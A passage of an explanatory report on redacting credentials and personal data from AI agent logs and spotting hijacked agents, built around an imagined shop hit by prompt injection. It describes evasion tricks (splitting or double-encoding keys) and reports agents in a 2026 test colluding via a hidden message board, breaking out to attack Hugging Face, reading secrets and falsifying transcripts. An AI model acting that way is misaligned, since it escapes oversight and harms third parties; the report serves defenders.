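| SpectralOps | Under 1% | 67% | Not measured |

A scanner has to find a secret only once for someone to revoke it, but redaction requires finding every occurrence, because a thief can use a single surviving copy of the shop's password. Most of the scanners did badly by that measure. However, the benchmark's secrets were collected with Gitleaks and TruffleHog, which probably raised both tools' scores.

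Newer comparisons have no clear winner. Mishra tested three scanners on ten types of key, and recall ranged from 60% for TruffleHog to 100% for Mishra's own scanner. But each scanner found either all or none of the keys of a given type, so the test amounted to ten observations per scanner, and the differences were not statistically significant. TruffleHog did better when several credentials appeared in the same file, because it finds some keys only when a related one is nearby.

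*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared scanners with Claude Opus, a large general-purpose model, on 194 credentials from one organisation's web applications. Claude Opus found 166, or 86%. A scanner called SecretSifter came next with 151, or 78%. A language model helped compile the list of correct answers, which may have favoured Claude Opus. SecretSifter's score is also hard to generalise, because its developer ran the evaluation and, as *SecretSifter* (2026) acknowledges, had written some of the scanner's rules knowing which types of credential the organisation used.

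Most of these tests used code, where secrets tend to appear in assignments and settings files. *SDLog* (Aghili, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead used 32,000 lines from the logs of 16 software systems. After extra training on 100 samples from the system being tested, its model found 99.5% of the sensitive items, which were identifiers such as user names, network addresses and file paths, and did not include passwords. The researchers had to agree on rules before labeling the data because they had disagreed a good deal about which items were sensitive, particularly identifiers and configuration details.

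*Soei* (2026) describes a search of real agent transcripts from five months of one developer's work. Patterns matched 1,326 records in 16 of 45 sessions. Of these, 208 were high-confidence matches from only five different tokens, so each token appeared about 40 times on average. Almost all the matched records were agent messages or tool arguments, and only 44 were prompts the developer had written. Nobody had labelled the transcripts by hand, so the number of secrets the patterns missed is unknown.

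### Secrets that agents make harder to find

Agents type a lot of terminal commands, and Apiiro found that Gitleaks and TruffleHog mostly miss the passwords in them, Cybernews reports. A rule for assignments can catch `PGPASSWORD=winter2026`, but MySQL accepts a password directly after `-p`, with no equals sign. To catch passwords like that, a scanner would need rules for each program's options. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes another case, from a process listing, where the key was a fallback value inside a longer shell expression.

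Models usually stream their replies a few characters at a time, and a harness may log each piece as it arrives. A redactor that checks each piece separately may miss a key split across two of them, with `AKIA` in one and the rest in the next. traceredact therefore holds back the end of each piece until the next one arrives. LangWatch scans large records in slices, and it also checks for credentials that cross from one slice to the next.

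Holding back some text does not help if the parts of a secret are in different messages. An attacker could tell the agent to send the first half of a key in one tool call and the second half in another. Even extra spaces can hide a value. When de Bourcy and colleagues inserted unusual spacing into private data of various kinds, Privacy Filter's recall was 63%.

Truncation, such as Claude Code's 512-character limit on tool arguments, can also split a secret. If the cut falls near the end of a key, a pattern that requires the full length won't match, even though most of the key is still in the log. Redacting before truncating avoids this.

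Encoding a secret changes its characters. In base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits, `winter2026` becomes `d2ludGVyMjAyNg==`. The redactor has to decode the text before searching it. Adding the encoded string to the list of secrets would not be enough, because base64 encodes characters in groups of three, so the result can change depending on what comes before the password. traceredact decodes text only if the user turns the option on, and it decodes only one layer, so an attacker who controls the agent can get around it by telling the agent to encode the password twice.

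Some agents work by looking at a screen, and their logs may include screenshots. A screenshot of a settings page can show an API key that no text pattern will find. Only one of the nine scanners in Basak and colleagues' comparison, a commercial one, used optical character recognition, which converts pictures of text into text.

Personal data is even harder to find because much of it has no fixed form. An email address has an @ sign, and Privacy Filter found 96% of them even when nothing else in the text identified them. It found only 21% of home addresses on their own, and 41% when a phrase before the address identified it. The shop's log will contain many home addresses, which patterns for keys and passwords won't catch.

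### Removing too much

Software can miss fewer secrets by redacting anything that looks suspicious. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) argues that recall generally matters more than precision, because a missed secret can lead to a serious breach. But LangWatch treats removing harmless text as a fault as serious as leaking a secret, and tries to leave commit hashes and ordinary identifiers readable.

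The argument for recall is stronger for code than for logs. A false alarm from a code scanner wastes a little of a developer's time but leaves the code intact, while a redactor that mistakes an ordinary value for a secret before the log is stored may permanently erase it.

Suppose a ticket comes from customer 4417, and the support agent looks up customer 4471 by mistake. The full log shows two different numbers, so the error is easy to see. If the redactor replaces both with `[CUSTOMER]`, the session looks normal. Neither number grants access to anything, but an engineer needs both to find the fault.

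Xu and colleagues measured this effect in their simulated workflows. In 60 of the 240 runs, they made the workflow use the wrong customer's records or mix records from different customers. A diagnostic program detected all 60 faults in the full traces. After five regex patterns had redacted items such as email addresses, phone numbers and keys, the program detected none of the faults, because it could no longer compare the customer in the request with the customer in the records.

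The regexes removed the evidence of all 60 faults but did little to hide the customers. Full customer identifiers were still recoverable in 163 of the 240 runs, partly because the patterns missed encoded email addresses in notifications. A matching program that also used fragments of identifiers could pick out the right customer from a list of 32 in 225 runs. The researchers designed both the workflows and the faults, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere.

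## What should replace a secret, and at what point should it be replaced?

Once software has found `winter2026` in a log, it has to put something in its place or leave a gap. That choice affects what an analyst can later work out about the session. Suppose the shop's log has this entry for the `http_post` call in session A:

`http_post body="postgres://support:winter2026@db.shop.example:5432/orders"`

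The redactor should change only the password, because the shop can use the rest of the address to identify which database and account are at risk. The table compares seven ways of doing this. The two hash tags in it are invented.

| Method | In place of `winter2026` | What the log still shows | Who can recover the password from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Perhaps not even that there was a password | Nobody |
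| Generic marker | `[REDACTED]` | Something sensitive was here | Nobody |
| Typed marker | `[DB_PASSWORD]` | What kind of value it was | Nobody |
| Plain hash | `[SHA256:5e0c19d7]` | Whether two values are equal | Anyone who can guess the password |
| Keyed hash | `[HMAC:b84f27a1]` | Whether two values are equal | Anyone who has the key and can guess the password |
| Reversible token | `[SECRET_0031]` | Whether two values are equal, if the shop reuses tokens | Anyone who can open the vault that holds the originals |
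| Synthetic value | `kqzdmv8305` | The format of the password | Anyone with the table of replacements, if there is one |

### Markers and reversible tokens

Deleting a secret can mislead readers, because `support:@db.shop.example` looks like an account with no password. Replacing the secret with a marker avoids this. OpenTelemetry's *Redaction Processor* (2026) documents a collector component that by default writes a fixed number of asterisks, which also hides the password's length.

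Markers that name the type of secret removed are more informative than generic ones. In an example from Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction*, the login header of a web request becomes `[REDACTED:bearer-token]`, and the rest of the command stays readable. LangWatch can still count leaked credentials from its `[SECRET]` markers after the values are removed.

But identical markers can stand for different values. In session A, the result of `read_config` and the arguments of `http_post` would both contain `[DB_PASSWORD]`. If the configuration file held three database passwords, the analyst couldn't tell which one went to the attacker and would have to change all three.

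With reversible tokens, the shop keeps a table of tokens and originals in a vault, a store with its own strict access controls. This seems a poor choice for passwords, since it creates another copy of a value the shop will cancel anyway. It makes more sense for personal data, because after session B the shop has to find out whose details went to the outsider so that it can tell that customer. Grafana keeps no such table, so its redactions are permanent. It advises customers who need to recover original values to redact in a separate layer that can reverse the change.

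### Reversing a plain hash

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards.

Edge Delta sells monitoring software with AI agents that investigate faults in customers' systems. Before each model call, the software replaces a secret with a marker that contains the secret's type and the first eight characters of its SHA-256 hash (Asan, 2026, *What the Model Never Sees*). The agent can then notice that a deployment record and an error message contain the same key, without seeing the key.

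However, a thief can recover the original value without reversing the hash if the value is easy to guess. Suppose the log contains the hash of a customer's ten-digit phone number. The thief can hash 0000000000, then 0000000001, and so on until an output matches. There are 10^10 candidates, so a computer that tries a million per second finishes in under three hours. If the thief saves the results, looking up the other phone numbers in the log takes almost no further work.

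Customer numbers are even easier to guess, because a four-digit number has only 10,000 possible values. The shop's password is not much safer. A list of 100,000 words, each followed by any of 100 years, has ten million entries and includes `winter2026`. At the same speed, the thief would try them all in ten seconds.

OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* warns about this for numeric user IDs, directly below a sample configuration that hashes user IDs with plain SHA-256.

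Shortening a hash gives little protection to a secret with few possible values. Asan writes that eight characters of a SHA-256 hash "are not something you reverse", which is right for a long random key because it has far too many candidates. But Edge Delta's software also redacts US social security numbers, which have nine digits and so at most 10^9 candidates. Eight hexadecimal characters can take 2^32 values, or about 4.3 billion. Someone who hashed every nine-digit number would find the real one and, on average, 10^9 / 2^32 = 0.23 wrong ones. About four times in five, only the real number would match.

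Short tags also collide. If the shop gave eight-character tags to 100,000 customers, it should expect about one pair to share a tag, and an analyst might mistake the two for one person. Longer tags avoid this.

### Adding a key to the hash

A keyed hash is computed from two inputs, the value and a private key:

tag = HMAC(key, value)

HMAC is the standard way to hash a value with a secret key. It hashes the key and value together, then hashes the result with the key again to produce a tag. A thief without the key can't compute tags for candidate values, such as 0000000000, to compare with the log. Guessing the key is also infeasible if it is random. OpenTelemetry requires a key of at least 32 bytes for HMAC with SHA-256, which allows 2^256 possible keys, and recommends HMAC over plain hashes for values with few possibilities, such as IP addresses.

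Equal values still get equal tags. In session A, the same tag appears in the result of `read_config` and in the arguments of `http_post`, so the analyst can see that the agent sent out the password it had just read. The mix-up between customers 4417 and 4471 also stays visible, because the two numbers get different tags. A detector can compare tags in the same way.

This only works if the redactor cuts out exactly the same characters each time. If it hashes the whole database address in one place and the password alone in another, the tags won't match, and a base64 copy of the password gets a third tag.

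The shop has to keep the key away from the log, because anyone with both can hash phone numbers until one matches a tag. After session B, the shop could do the same with its customers' phone numbers to identify the customer, so it would not need a vault of originals. But if it changes the key, a customer's new tags will no longer match the old ones.

Keyed hashes reveal some information even when the key is safe. A reader can see that one customer wrote 12 times in a week. Someone who can read the log and submit tickets can test a guess by submitting a ticket with a particular phone number and checking whether its tag has appeared before.

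### Replacements that an agent can still use

A replacement in a log only has to make sense to the person or program reading it. If the text also goes to the model, the replacement has to work in tool calls too, because the model may copy it into its next one. According to Asan, after an agent passes a credential to a tool, the conversation shows a placeholder instead of the credential. If the agent sends the same arguments again, the tool receives the placeholder and the call fails. Edge Delta accepts these failures in order to keep credentials from the model provider.

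*SlotGuard*, a July 2026 workshop paper by two researchers at the University of Illinois, describes a program meant to avoid them. SlotGuard normally runs in the harness and rewrites prompts, tool calls and tool results before they go to the provider. The researchers assume the provider runs the model correctly but may keep what it receives.

SlotGuard first looks for sensitive values. Fast rules find known folders, email addresses, login headers, and passwords in commands. A small model on the same machine can also suggest file names or customer names that the rules miss. SlotGuard accepts a suggestion only if the exact text occurs in the input and the task allows that type of slot.

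One approach replaces each sensitive part of a file path with a placeholder labeled by type. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The provider no longer sees the user's name, the company or the person in the file name. The rewritten path still shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder, and the model can use it in a command.

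The numbers in these slots are a readable stand-in for keyed hashes, which SlotGuard computes as

u = HMAC(k, type ‖ value)

where k is a new key for each session and ‖ joins two strings. The new key prevents the provider from matching tags between sessions, although it might still recognise a project from the parts of the path that SlotGuard keeps. Because the type is part of the input, a value that SlotGuard classified differently on two occasions would get two tags.

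SlotGuard replaces secrets with synthetic values. It keeps features of the secret's format, such as the length, any standard prefix and the kinds of characters, and draws the rest at random. If the draw is uniform, the new characters contain no information about the old ones beyond the format. The model receives, for example, a normal-looking database address and can build a valid command with it. A marker such as `API_KEY` might lead the model to treat the credential as missing.

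SlotGuard stores each original value and its replacement in a table for the session. It also keeps a graph that links each protected value to related text in other turns, such as a key that appears in pieces or inside a longer string. The links rely on keywords and patterns, so they don't cover paraphrases.

When the model requests a tool call, SlotGuard replaces the slots with the original values locally. It first checks that each slot is in the table, has the expected type and points inside the allowed folders. It treats a credential that the model made up as ordinary text.

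Restoring values could expose the real password in session A. The model would see only a synthetic password, but if it put that password in an `http_post` call, SlotGuard might replace it with the real one, which would then go to the attacker. The researchers acknowledge that SlotGuard cannot stop theft by prompt injection.

### How well SlotGuard worked

Researchers planted 852 credentials in 200 invented sessions. Typed markers modelled on an existing tool, VibeGuard, leaked 23.5% of them, while the full SlotGuard system leaked none.

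The 23.5% consists entirely of 200 credentials split across sessions, with one piece in each. Synthetic values without the session graph leaked the same share, so the improvement came from linking the pieces, not from the form of the replacement. The figure also depends on how many split credentials the researchers planted, and real agents may split credentials much less often.

The form of the replacement mattered a great deal for whether the agent could still work. The researchers gave four models 200 invented tasks, with these success rates:

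| Model | Original text | Generic markers | Typed markers | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| gpt-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

A second test used file references from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work. With SlotGuard, three of the models scored the same as on the original text, and DeepSeek scored 7.5 points lower. Generic markers scored zero. The test is smaller than its 160 items suggest, because they are 40 file references placed in four folder layouts each. It also measured only whether the model chose the right file, not whether it could finish a task.

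The fast rules took about 14 microseconds per turn, a negligible delay, but found only 40% of the sensitive names in a test of 30 file names. Adding the small local model raised that to 100% but took about three-quarters of a second per pass. SlotGuard also missed one of 24 deliberately difficult inputs, the path `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, a common location for an administrator's private key.

The same researchers built SlotGuard, wrote most of the test sessions and decided what counted as sensitive. They did not test it on real transcripts, compare it with commercial scanners or have anyone try to reconstruct hidden values from the surrounding text. The advantage of realistic replacements is probably real, because the gap between 2.5% and about 90% is very large and similar across models. The leak rate of zero is much less likely to hold on text the researchers had not seen when they wrote the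 rules.

A typed marker or keyed hash is enough in a log that people and detectors only read, because nobody has to run the commands in it. A synthetic password would be worse, because an analyst could mistake it for a real one and waste time trying to revoke it.

### Six places to remove a secret

The shop can remove a secret at several points between the agent and the analyst's screen. The later it removes the secret, the more copies remain and the more people it has to trust. In the table, each row from the harness down adds to the rows above it.

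| Where the shop removes the secret | Copies that stay raw | Who the shop has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Vault, before the agent sees it | The vault's own copy | Whoever runs the vault |
| Harness, before the model call | Tool results and files on the shop's machine | Whoever maintains the harness and tools |
| Exporter, before the log leaves the application | The conversation, including the model provider's copy | The provider, and each team that sets up an exporter |
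| Collector | Records on their way to the collector | Whoever runs the collector |
| Ingestion, as the log store receives records | Records in the store's incoming queue | The log vendor |
| Display | The whole log store and its backups | Everyone who can query the store directly |

### A vault that signs in for the agent

The surest way to keep a credential out of the log is to never give it to the agent. The shop can store the credential in a vault and have a component that the agent can't access add it to each request.

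In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a product that does this, Corvic Security Vault. All five researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they ran the tests in their own account on 27 September 2026. The agent's code names a connector, a stored record of a service and its credential. The vault then adds the credential only to requests for that service's own address.

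The researchers recorded a prediction for each of 16 probes before running them, and all 16 were correct. In one probe, code in the agent's sandbox asked GitHub which account it was using, without supplying a credential. GitHub returned an account, so the vault must have supplied the credential. Without this check, the other results would mean little, because a sandbox with no network access would also leak nothing.

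In the other probes, the researchers looked for the credential in the sandbox's 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations. They also sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would attach the GitHub credential to a request for another site. They found no credential, although a search by pattern can miss one in an unfamiliar format.

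A second connector, to an economic data service, failed because the service takes its key in the web address, but the connector was set up to have the vault send it in a header. The service rejected the request and nothing leaked. Kenney and colleagues scored connectivity and security separately, so this failure does not count against the 16 out of 16.

Sixteen probes of a vendor's own product show that the design can work, but they are little evidence of how well it would resist an attack. The researchers did not check how the vault encrypts credentials, how it separates one customer from another or what happens when a service redirects a request. A vault is also an attractive target. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets it stored for users' applications.

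If the shop had used such a vault for its database, `read_config` would have had no password to return in session A. (Corvic's product adds credentials to web requests, so the shop would need an equivalent for database connections.) The vault would not have changed session B, because the agent was allowed to send replies and needed no stolen credential. Kenney and colleagues rate the danger from a connector with too many permissions at 20 out of 25 without the vault and 15 with it. These ratings are their own judgements, but the small reduction makes sense because the vault does not limit what an authorised call can do.

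A vault also can't hide personal data that the agent has to read in order to answer a ticket.

### The harness

The harness is the last place where the shop can keep a secret from the model provider. Redacting there can protect the log too, as long as the harness logs the redacted arguments of each tool call. If it restores the real password for a call and then logs the arguments it ran, the log will contain the password.

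Edge Delta's redactor fails open, meaning that text goes through unredacted when the redactor breaks. Asan explains that if it failed closed and blocked the text instead, every bug in it would stop the agent, possibly in the middle of an outage that the agent is investigating. A fault in one pattern normally disables only that pattern. If the software can't reach its redaction settings, it uses the last known ones for up to a day.

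That reasoning suits an emergency tool better than it suits the shop, where a complaint about a parcel can usually wait until someone has fixed the redactor. Edge Delta also deliberately leaves names, email addresses and phone numbers unredacted because engineers need them to trace faults, but these are among the main things the shop needs to protect.

Grafana's redaction before the model call skips the model's thinking, the text that some models write before they answer, because any change would invalidate a signature that the provider uses to check that text. If the model repeated a password in its thinking, the password would go back to the provider with the next request.

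### The exporter

Redaction in the exporter cleans the log before it leaves the application, but the model and the tools still receive the original text. Databricks' *Redact PII from traces before export* describes this for MLflow, a tool for tracing AI applications, where the owner registers a function that edits each span before export.

The sample code there also uses crude redaction rules. To hide bank account numbers, it replaces any ten digits in a row in the messages, which would also hide ten-digit phone numbers and leave the last six digits of an unbroken 16-digit card number visible. It also replaces the entire output of every tool. If the shop copied that rule, its log would lose the evidence that `read_config` had returned a password.

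Langfuse's *Masking sensitive LLM data*, from another maker of tracing software, describes a similar function for Python programs. The function can change a span's attributes but not its name or the events attached to it, so a secret in either would remain unmasked. It also covers only the records that go to Langfuse. If the shop sends the same spans to its SIEM through a second exporter, the SIEM receives an unredacted copy.

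When this function crashes, Langfuse drops the whole batch of records. No secret gets out, but the shop loses part of its log. An attacker who found text that crashes the function could put it in a ticket to erase the record of the attack. It would be better to drop the text and keep the metadata, so that the log still showed that `read_config` and `http_post` had run. Langfuse does something close to this for one minor error. If the function returns a value of the wrong type, Langfuse deletes only that attribute.

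Grafana's exporter can redact secrets, but this feature is off by default, and it skips users' messages unless a second setting is also changed. Without the second setting, a password that a customer pasted into a complaint would reach the log if the shop's harness passed tickets to the model as user messages. Grafana's documentation is also inconsistent about whether the exporter scans the model's replies, since one passage includes assistant text and another excludes generated text. The shop should test this with a fake key before relying on it.

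### The collector

Redaction in the exporter depends on every team setting it up correctly. A company with many agents can instead apply one set of rules in the collector, which all their records pass through. The records are still unredacted when they leave each application, so the company has to encrypt the connection and either run the collector itself or trust whoever does.

OpenTelemetry's redaction component removes every field that isn't on a list of allowed fields. If the list is empty, it removes them all, so forgetting to fill in the list loses data but exposes none. In the fields that remain, it can mask matching text or replace it with a plain or keyed hash. It can also add a note of what it removed. In the most detailed setting, the note names the removed fields, which can reveal information. For example, a removed field called `credit_card` suggests that the customer paid by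 card. The middle setting gives only a count.

A second OpenTelemetry component, the transform processor, rewrites fields by rule. When a rule fails with an error, the collector drops the data in `propagate` mode, while in `ignore` mode it logs the error and continues with the next rule. In `ignore` mode, a record can therefore leave the processor with its secret intact because the rule that should have removed it failed. `propagate` used to be the default, but OpenTelemetry's *Transform Processor* lists a change, now marked stable, that makes `ignore` the default.

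A company that relied on the old default could therefore start exporting secrets after an upgrade, even if it hadn't changed its configuration. Netdata, another monitoring company, advises choosing `propagate` only when losing the data is better than forwarding it unchanged, which is usually the case for a rule that removes passwords.

### Ingestion

The log store can also redact records as they arrive. LangWatch does this by default before it stores anything, although customers can switch it off. The company that runs the store still receives the raw text, which matters most when that company is an outside vendor.

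Redacting records before they reach the database can still leave secrets stored elsewhere. Langfuse's *Data Masking* describes a feature for customers who run Langfuse on their own servers. Langfuse sends each record to a redaction service that the customer provides, then puts the redacted version in a searchable database. But by then it has already written the original, including any secrets, to a separate file store, which the customer has to protect as carefully as an unredacted log.

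If the redaction service takes longer than half a second or returns an error, Langfuse retries once by default. If the retry also fails, it processes the record unredacted and writes a warning to its own log, though a customer can choose to drop such records instead. Langfuse therefore fails closed in the exporter but fails open by default at ingestion, and a customer who has read about only one could easily be wrong about the other. Records that arrive through an older connection skip the redaction service altogether.

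### Display

The last option is to store the raw log and hide sensitive values when someone opens it. This preserves all the evidence, and the shop can reveal a value to an investigator who needs it. But every password and home address remains in the stored log, its backups and any exported files. If the masking breaks, every user of the log viewer may see the raw values.

Databricks offers a process that redacts traces already stored in its tables. It can clean up old logs without changes to the application, but the raw text stays in the tables until the process runs.

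Masking on screen gives little protection against someone who copies the stored data, as the thieves did in the Drift case.

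## Which messages and tool calls suggest that an agent has been compromised?

The shop needs the log to catch sessions such as A and B. A single tool call rarely proves that an agent is working for an attacker, so analysts look for signals, which are events that occur more often in attacked sessions than in harmless ones. Each of the eight signals in this table can also have an innocent cause.

| Signal | Innocent cause | What the log must contain |
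|---|---|---|
| A tool or destination the agent has never used before | The shop added a feature | Tool names, and addresses for destinations |
| A sensitive call soon after the agent read untrusted text | The ticket raised a question that needs the data | Tool names and times |
| Data from one result in a later outgoing call | A reply repeats the customer's own order | Both texts, or keyed hashes of the values |
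| Arguments outside their usual range | A business customer has hundreds of orders | Arguments |
| Repeated refusals and retries | A service is down or a password has expired | Tool names and outcomes |
| A sudden rise in volume | A courier strike causes a rush of complaints | Times, counts and sizes |
| Use of a planted fake credential | A member of staff tries it by mistake | Nothing, because the alarm comes from elsewhere |
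| Messages between agents that work separately | Programs leave temporary files in shared storage | Records of the shared storage, including the text |

### Tools, destinations and timing

Novelty is the easiest signal to check. The shop can list the tools and web addresses its agent has used in the past three months and flag anything new. A hijacked agent often has to do something that its ordinary work doesn't require, such as calling `read_config` and `http_post` in session A. A metadata-only log would omit the web address, but the connection passes through the shop's firewall, which may record the address. Detectors that learn a baseline also consider how often, and in what order, the agent uses its tools.

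An agent can follow hidden instructions only after reading them, so the calls it makes after reading untrusted text are more suspicious than others. To use this signal, the shop has to label the tools that return text outsiders can write and those that return sensitive data. The agent looks up a customer after almost every ticket, so the shop can't treat every sensitive call after a ticket as suspicious. The signal is more useful for calls such as `read_config`, which a ticket should rarely lead to.

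### Arguments and results

A detector can find stolen data, such as the database address in session A, by comparing each outgoing call with earlier tool results. It should compare only sensitive values, because a legitimate reply also repeats words from the ticket. It can compare keyed hashes instead of the values themselves, but neither method works if the agent encrypts or rewords the data before sending it.

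Unusual arguments can reveal misuse of a tool that the agent needs every day. The support agent normally looks up the customer who wrote the ticket. If it looks up customers 4417, 4418, 4419 and so on, someone may be copying the database. The recipient's address in session B is also unusual. Metadata can sometimes substitute for the argument, since a request for 10,000 tickets, for example, would show up in the size of the result.

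### Failures and volume

When a tool call fails, the harness returns the error to the model, which may try another way to reach the same goal. Five identical failures suggest that a service is down, but five failed attempts to read the same configuration file with different tools suggest that the agent is looking for a way around a restriction. Metadata can show the failures, but an analyst needs the calls' arguments to see that all five had the same target.

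SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for software accounts that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human". The support agent already works like that on a normal day, so the shop should compare its volume of activity with the number of tickets and look for mismatches, such as 40 customer lookups for one ticket.

### Planted credentials

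The shop can put a fake credential where the agent has no reason to look for one. For example, it could put a fake administrator's key in the configuration file. The key grants no access, but the service it appears to belong to raises an alarm whenever someone tries it. The Dragos team used the same principle to trace stolen prompts.

False alarms are rare because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, although a scanner that tests whether keys are live could trigger one. The alarm doesn't depend on the agent's log, so it works even if the shop records no content. It would also catch an agent that tried the key on its own initiative to settle a refund.

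However, the alarm only works if someone uses the fake key. In session A the agent sent out only the database address, so a fake administrator's key in the same file would have gone unused. Session B did not involve a credential. The shop could add an invented customer to its database with an email address that appears nowhere else, and any message to that address would suggest that someone had copied the database. This would not have helped in session B, because the agent disclosed a real customer's details.

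### Messages between agents

Suppose the shop runs 50 copies of its agent, each with its own tickets. The copies have no reason to communicate, but they could do it through anything they can all write to, such as a shared folder or the notes on a ticket. One hijacked agent could use this to pass hidden instructions or a stolen password to the others.

Metadata may show an agent writing to a place it normally only reads from, and other agents then reading what it wrote. An analyst usually needs the item's text to tell whether it is a message or a temporary file. File and folder names can also contain messages, so a log that omits file contents but keeps the names may still contain the evidence.

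### A rule written out in full

Most of these signals are weak on their own, so detectors combine them. One useful rule flags a session when three things happen in this order:

1. A tool returns text that an outsider could have written.
2. A later call returns sensitive data.
3. A call after that sends data outside the shop.

An attacker who wants to steal data by prompt injection usually needs the agent to have a tool that returns untrusted text, one that returns sensitive data, and one that sends data out. At the shop, `read_ticket` returns untrusted text, `read_customer` and `read_config` return sensitive data, and `http_post` and `send_reply` send data out.

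The rule flags session A at `http_post` and session B at `send_reply`. It also flags every normal session, because the agent's job is to read a ticket, look up the customer and reply. The shop can fix this by changing the last condition to "a later call sends data to anyone other than the customer whose record the agent read".

| Condition | Normal session | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|---|
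| Untrusted text read | `read_ticket` | `read_ticket` | `read_ticket` |
| Sensitive data read | `read_customer` | `read_customer`, `read_config` | `read_customer` |
| Data sent to someone else | No, `send_reply` goes to the customer | Yes, `http_post` goes to a stranger | Yes, `send_reply` goes to an outsider |
| Result | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

The revised rule needs both the reply's recipient and the email address in the customer's record, or keyed hashes of the two. Without them, the shop has to treat all replies alike. If it counts every reply as suspicious, it flags every session. If it ignores replies, it still catches session A but misses session B.

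Even with the addresses, the rule would wrongly flag a customer who writes from a second email account. It could also miss attacks if the agent handles several tickets in one session. The agent might look up a customer for one ticket, then read a hostile ticket that tells it to send that customer's details elsewhere. The shop could catch this by accepting the first two conditions in either order, but would get more false alarms. The rule would still miss an attack that spans two sessions, such as when the agent saves hidden instructions in a note and follows them the next day.

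A detector that reads the log can flag session A only after `http_post` has sent the password. To prevent the theft, the harness would have to apply the rule before running `http_post` and hold the call for approval.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to run it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' transcripts and messages for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board from 8 to 13 July, and that about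 700 of these agents joined the attack.

Agents had begun leaving messages well before that. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent asked for a missing file on an internal server that supplied software packages. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI had asked these agents to attack software, so a port sweep may have looked like part of their work.

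Agents had gained administrator control of the package server the day before that alert. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had made the server unavailable. It rebuilt the server and removed the agents' shared login, but the incident response leaders did not know the message board existed or understand why it mattered.

Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, and agents succeeded about 35 hours later. OpenAI's timeline includes no alert for the failures or the success. The next alert in the timeline came on 19 July.

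Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner. Agents first extracted data from its production systems early on Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, describes a detection system that uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in security records. Hugging Face detected the intrusion "earlier this week" from several signals together. A Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) ends on Monday, 13 July, so detection probably took about two days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts had been too slow.

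The timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. Investigators reconstructed the actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over, then matched those logs with Hugging Face's own. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, from the security company Kaspersky, says that an agent's many failed attempts can help defenders notice an attack but can also hide the actions that matter.

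Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack commands in it. It then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. This also kept the credentials in the log from reaching another company.

On 19 July, unusual calls to systems that manage identities and permissions triggered an alert at OpenAI. The calls were part of new activity against OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

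The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved outside its network. It asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered its role.

OpenAI therefore had several signals before the break-in, and people had seen some of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

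More detection rules would not necessarily have helped. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, has matched each stage of the intrusion to rules it already offered. But matching them after the attack does not show how many false alarms the rules would raise in an ordinary week, or whether anyone would act on their alerts.

Planted credentials might have provided a clearer warning, because the agents tried out credentials they had found. On the evening of 11 July, for example, they checked that a token for Hugging Face's messaging system worked. A fake token in the same place could have raised an alarm then. OpenAI is now adding "deception-based tripwires", which could include planted credentials, but it has not explained what they are.

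### Falsified transcripts

The agents also tried to alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, where the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the changes they saw were small. The percentage is uncertain because they relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

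OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Tampering could leave those logs accurate, since a log can correctly record the command an agent requested while a different command runs. A record from a system the agent can't control, such as a firewall, would help analysts check what happened.

### Three breaches in old transcripts

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Anthropic then reviewed the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

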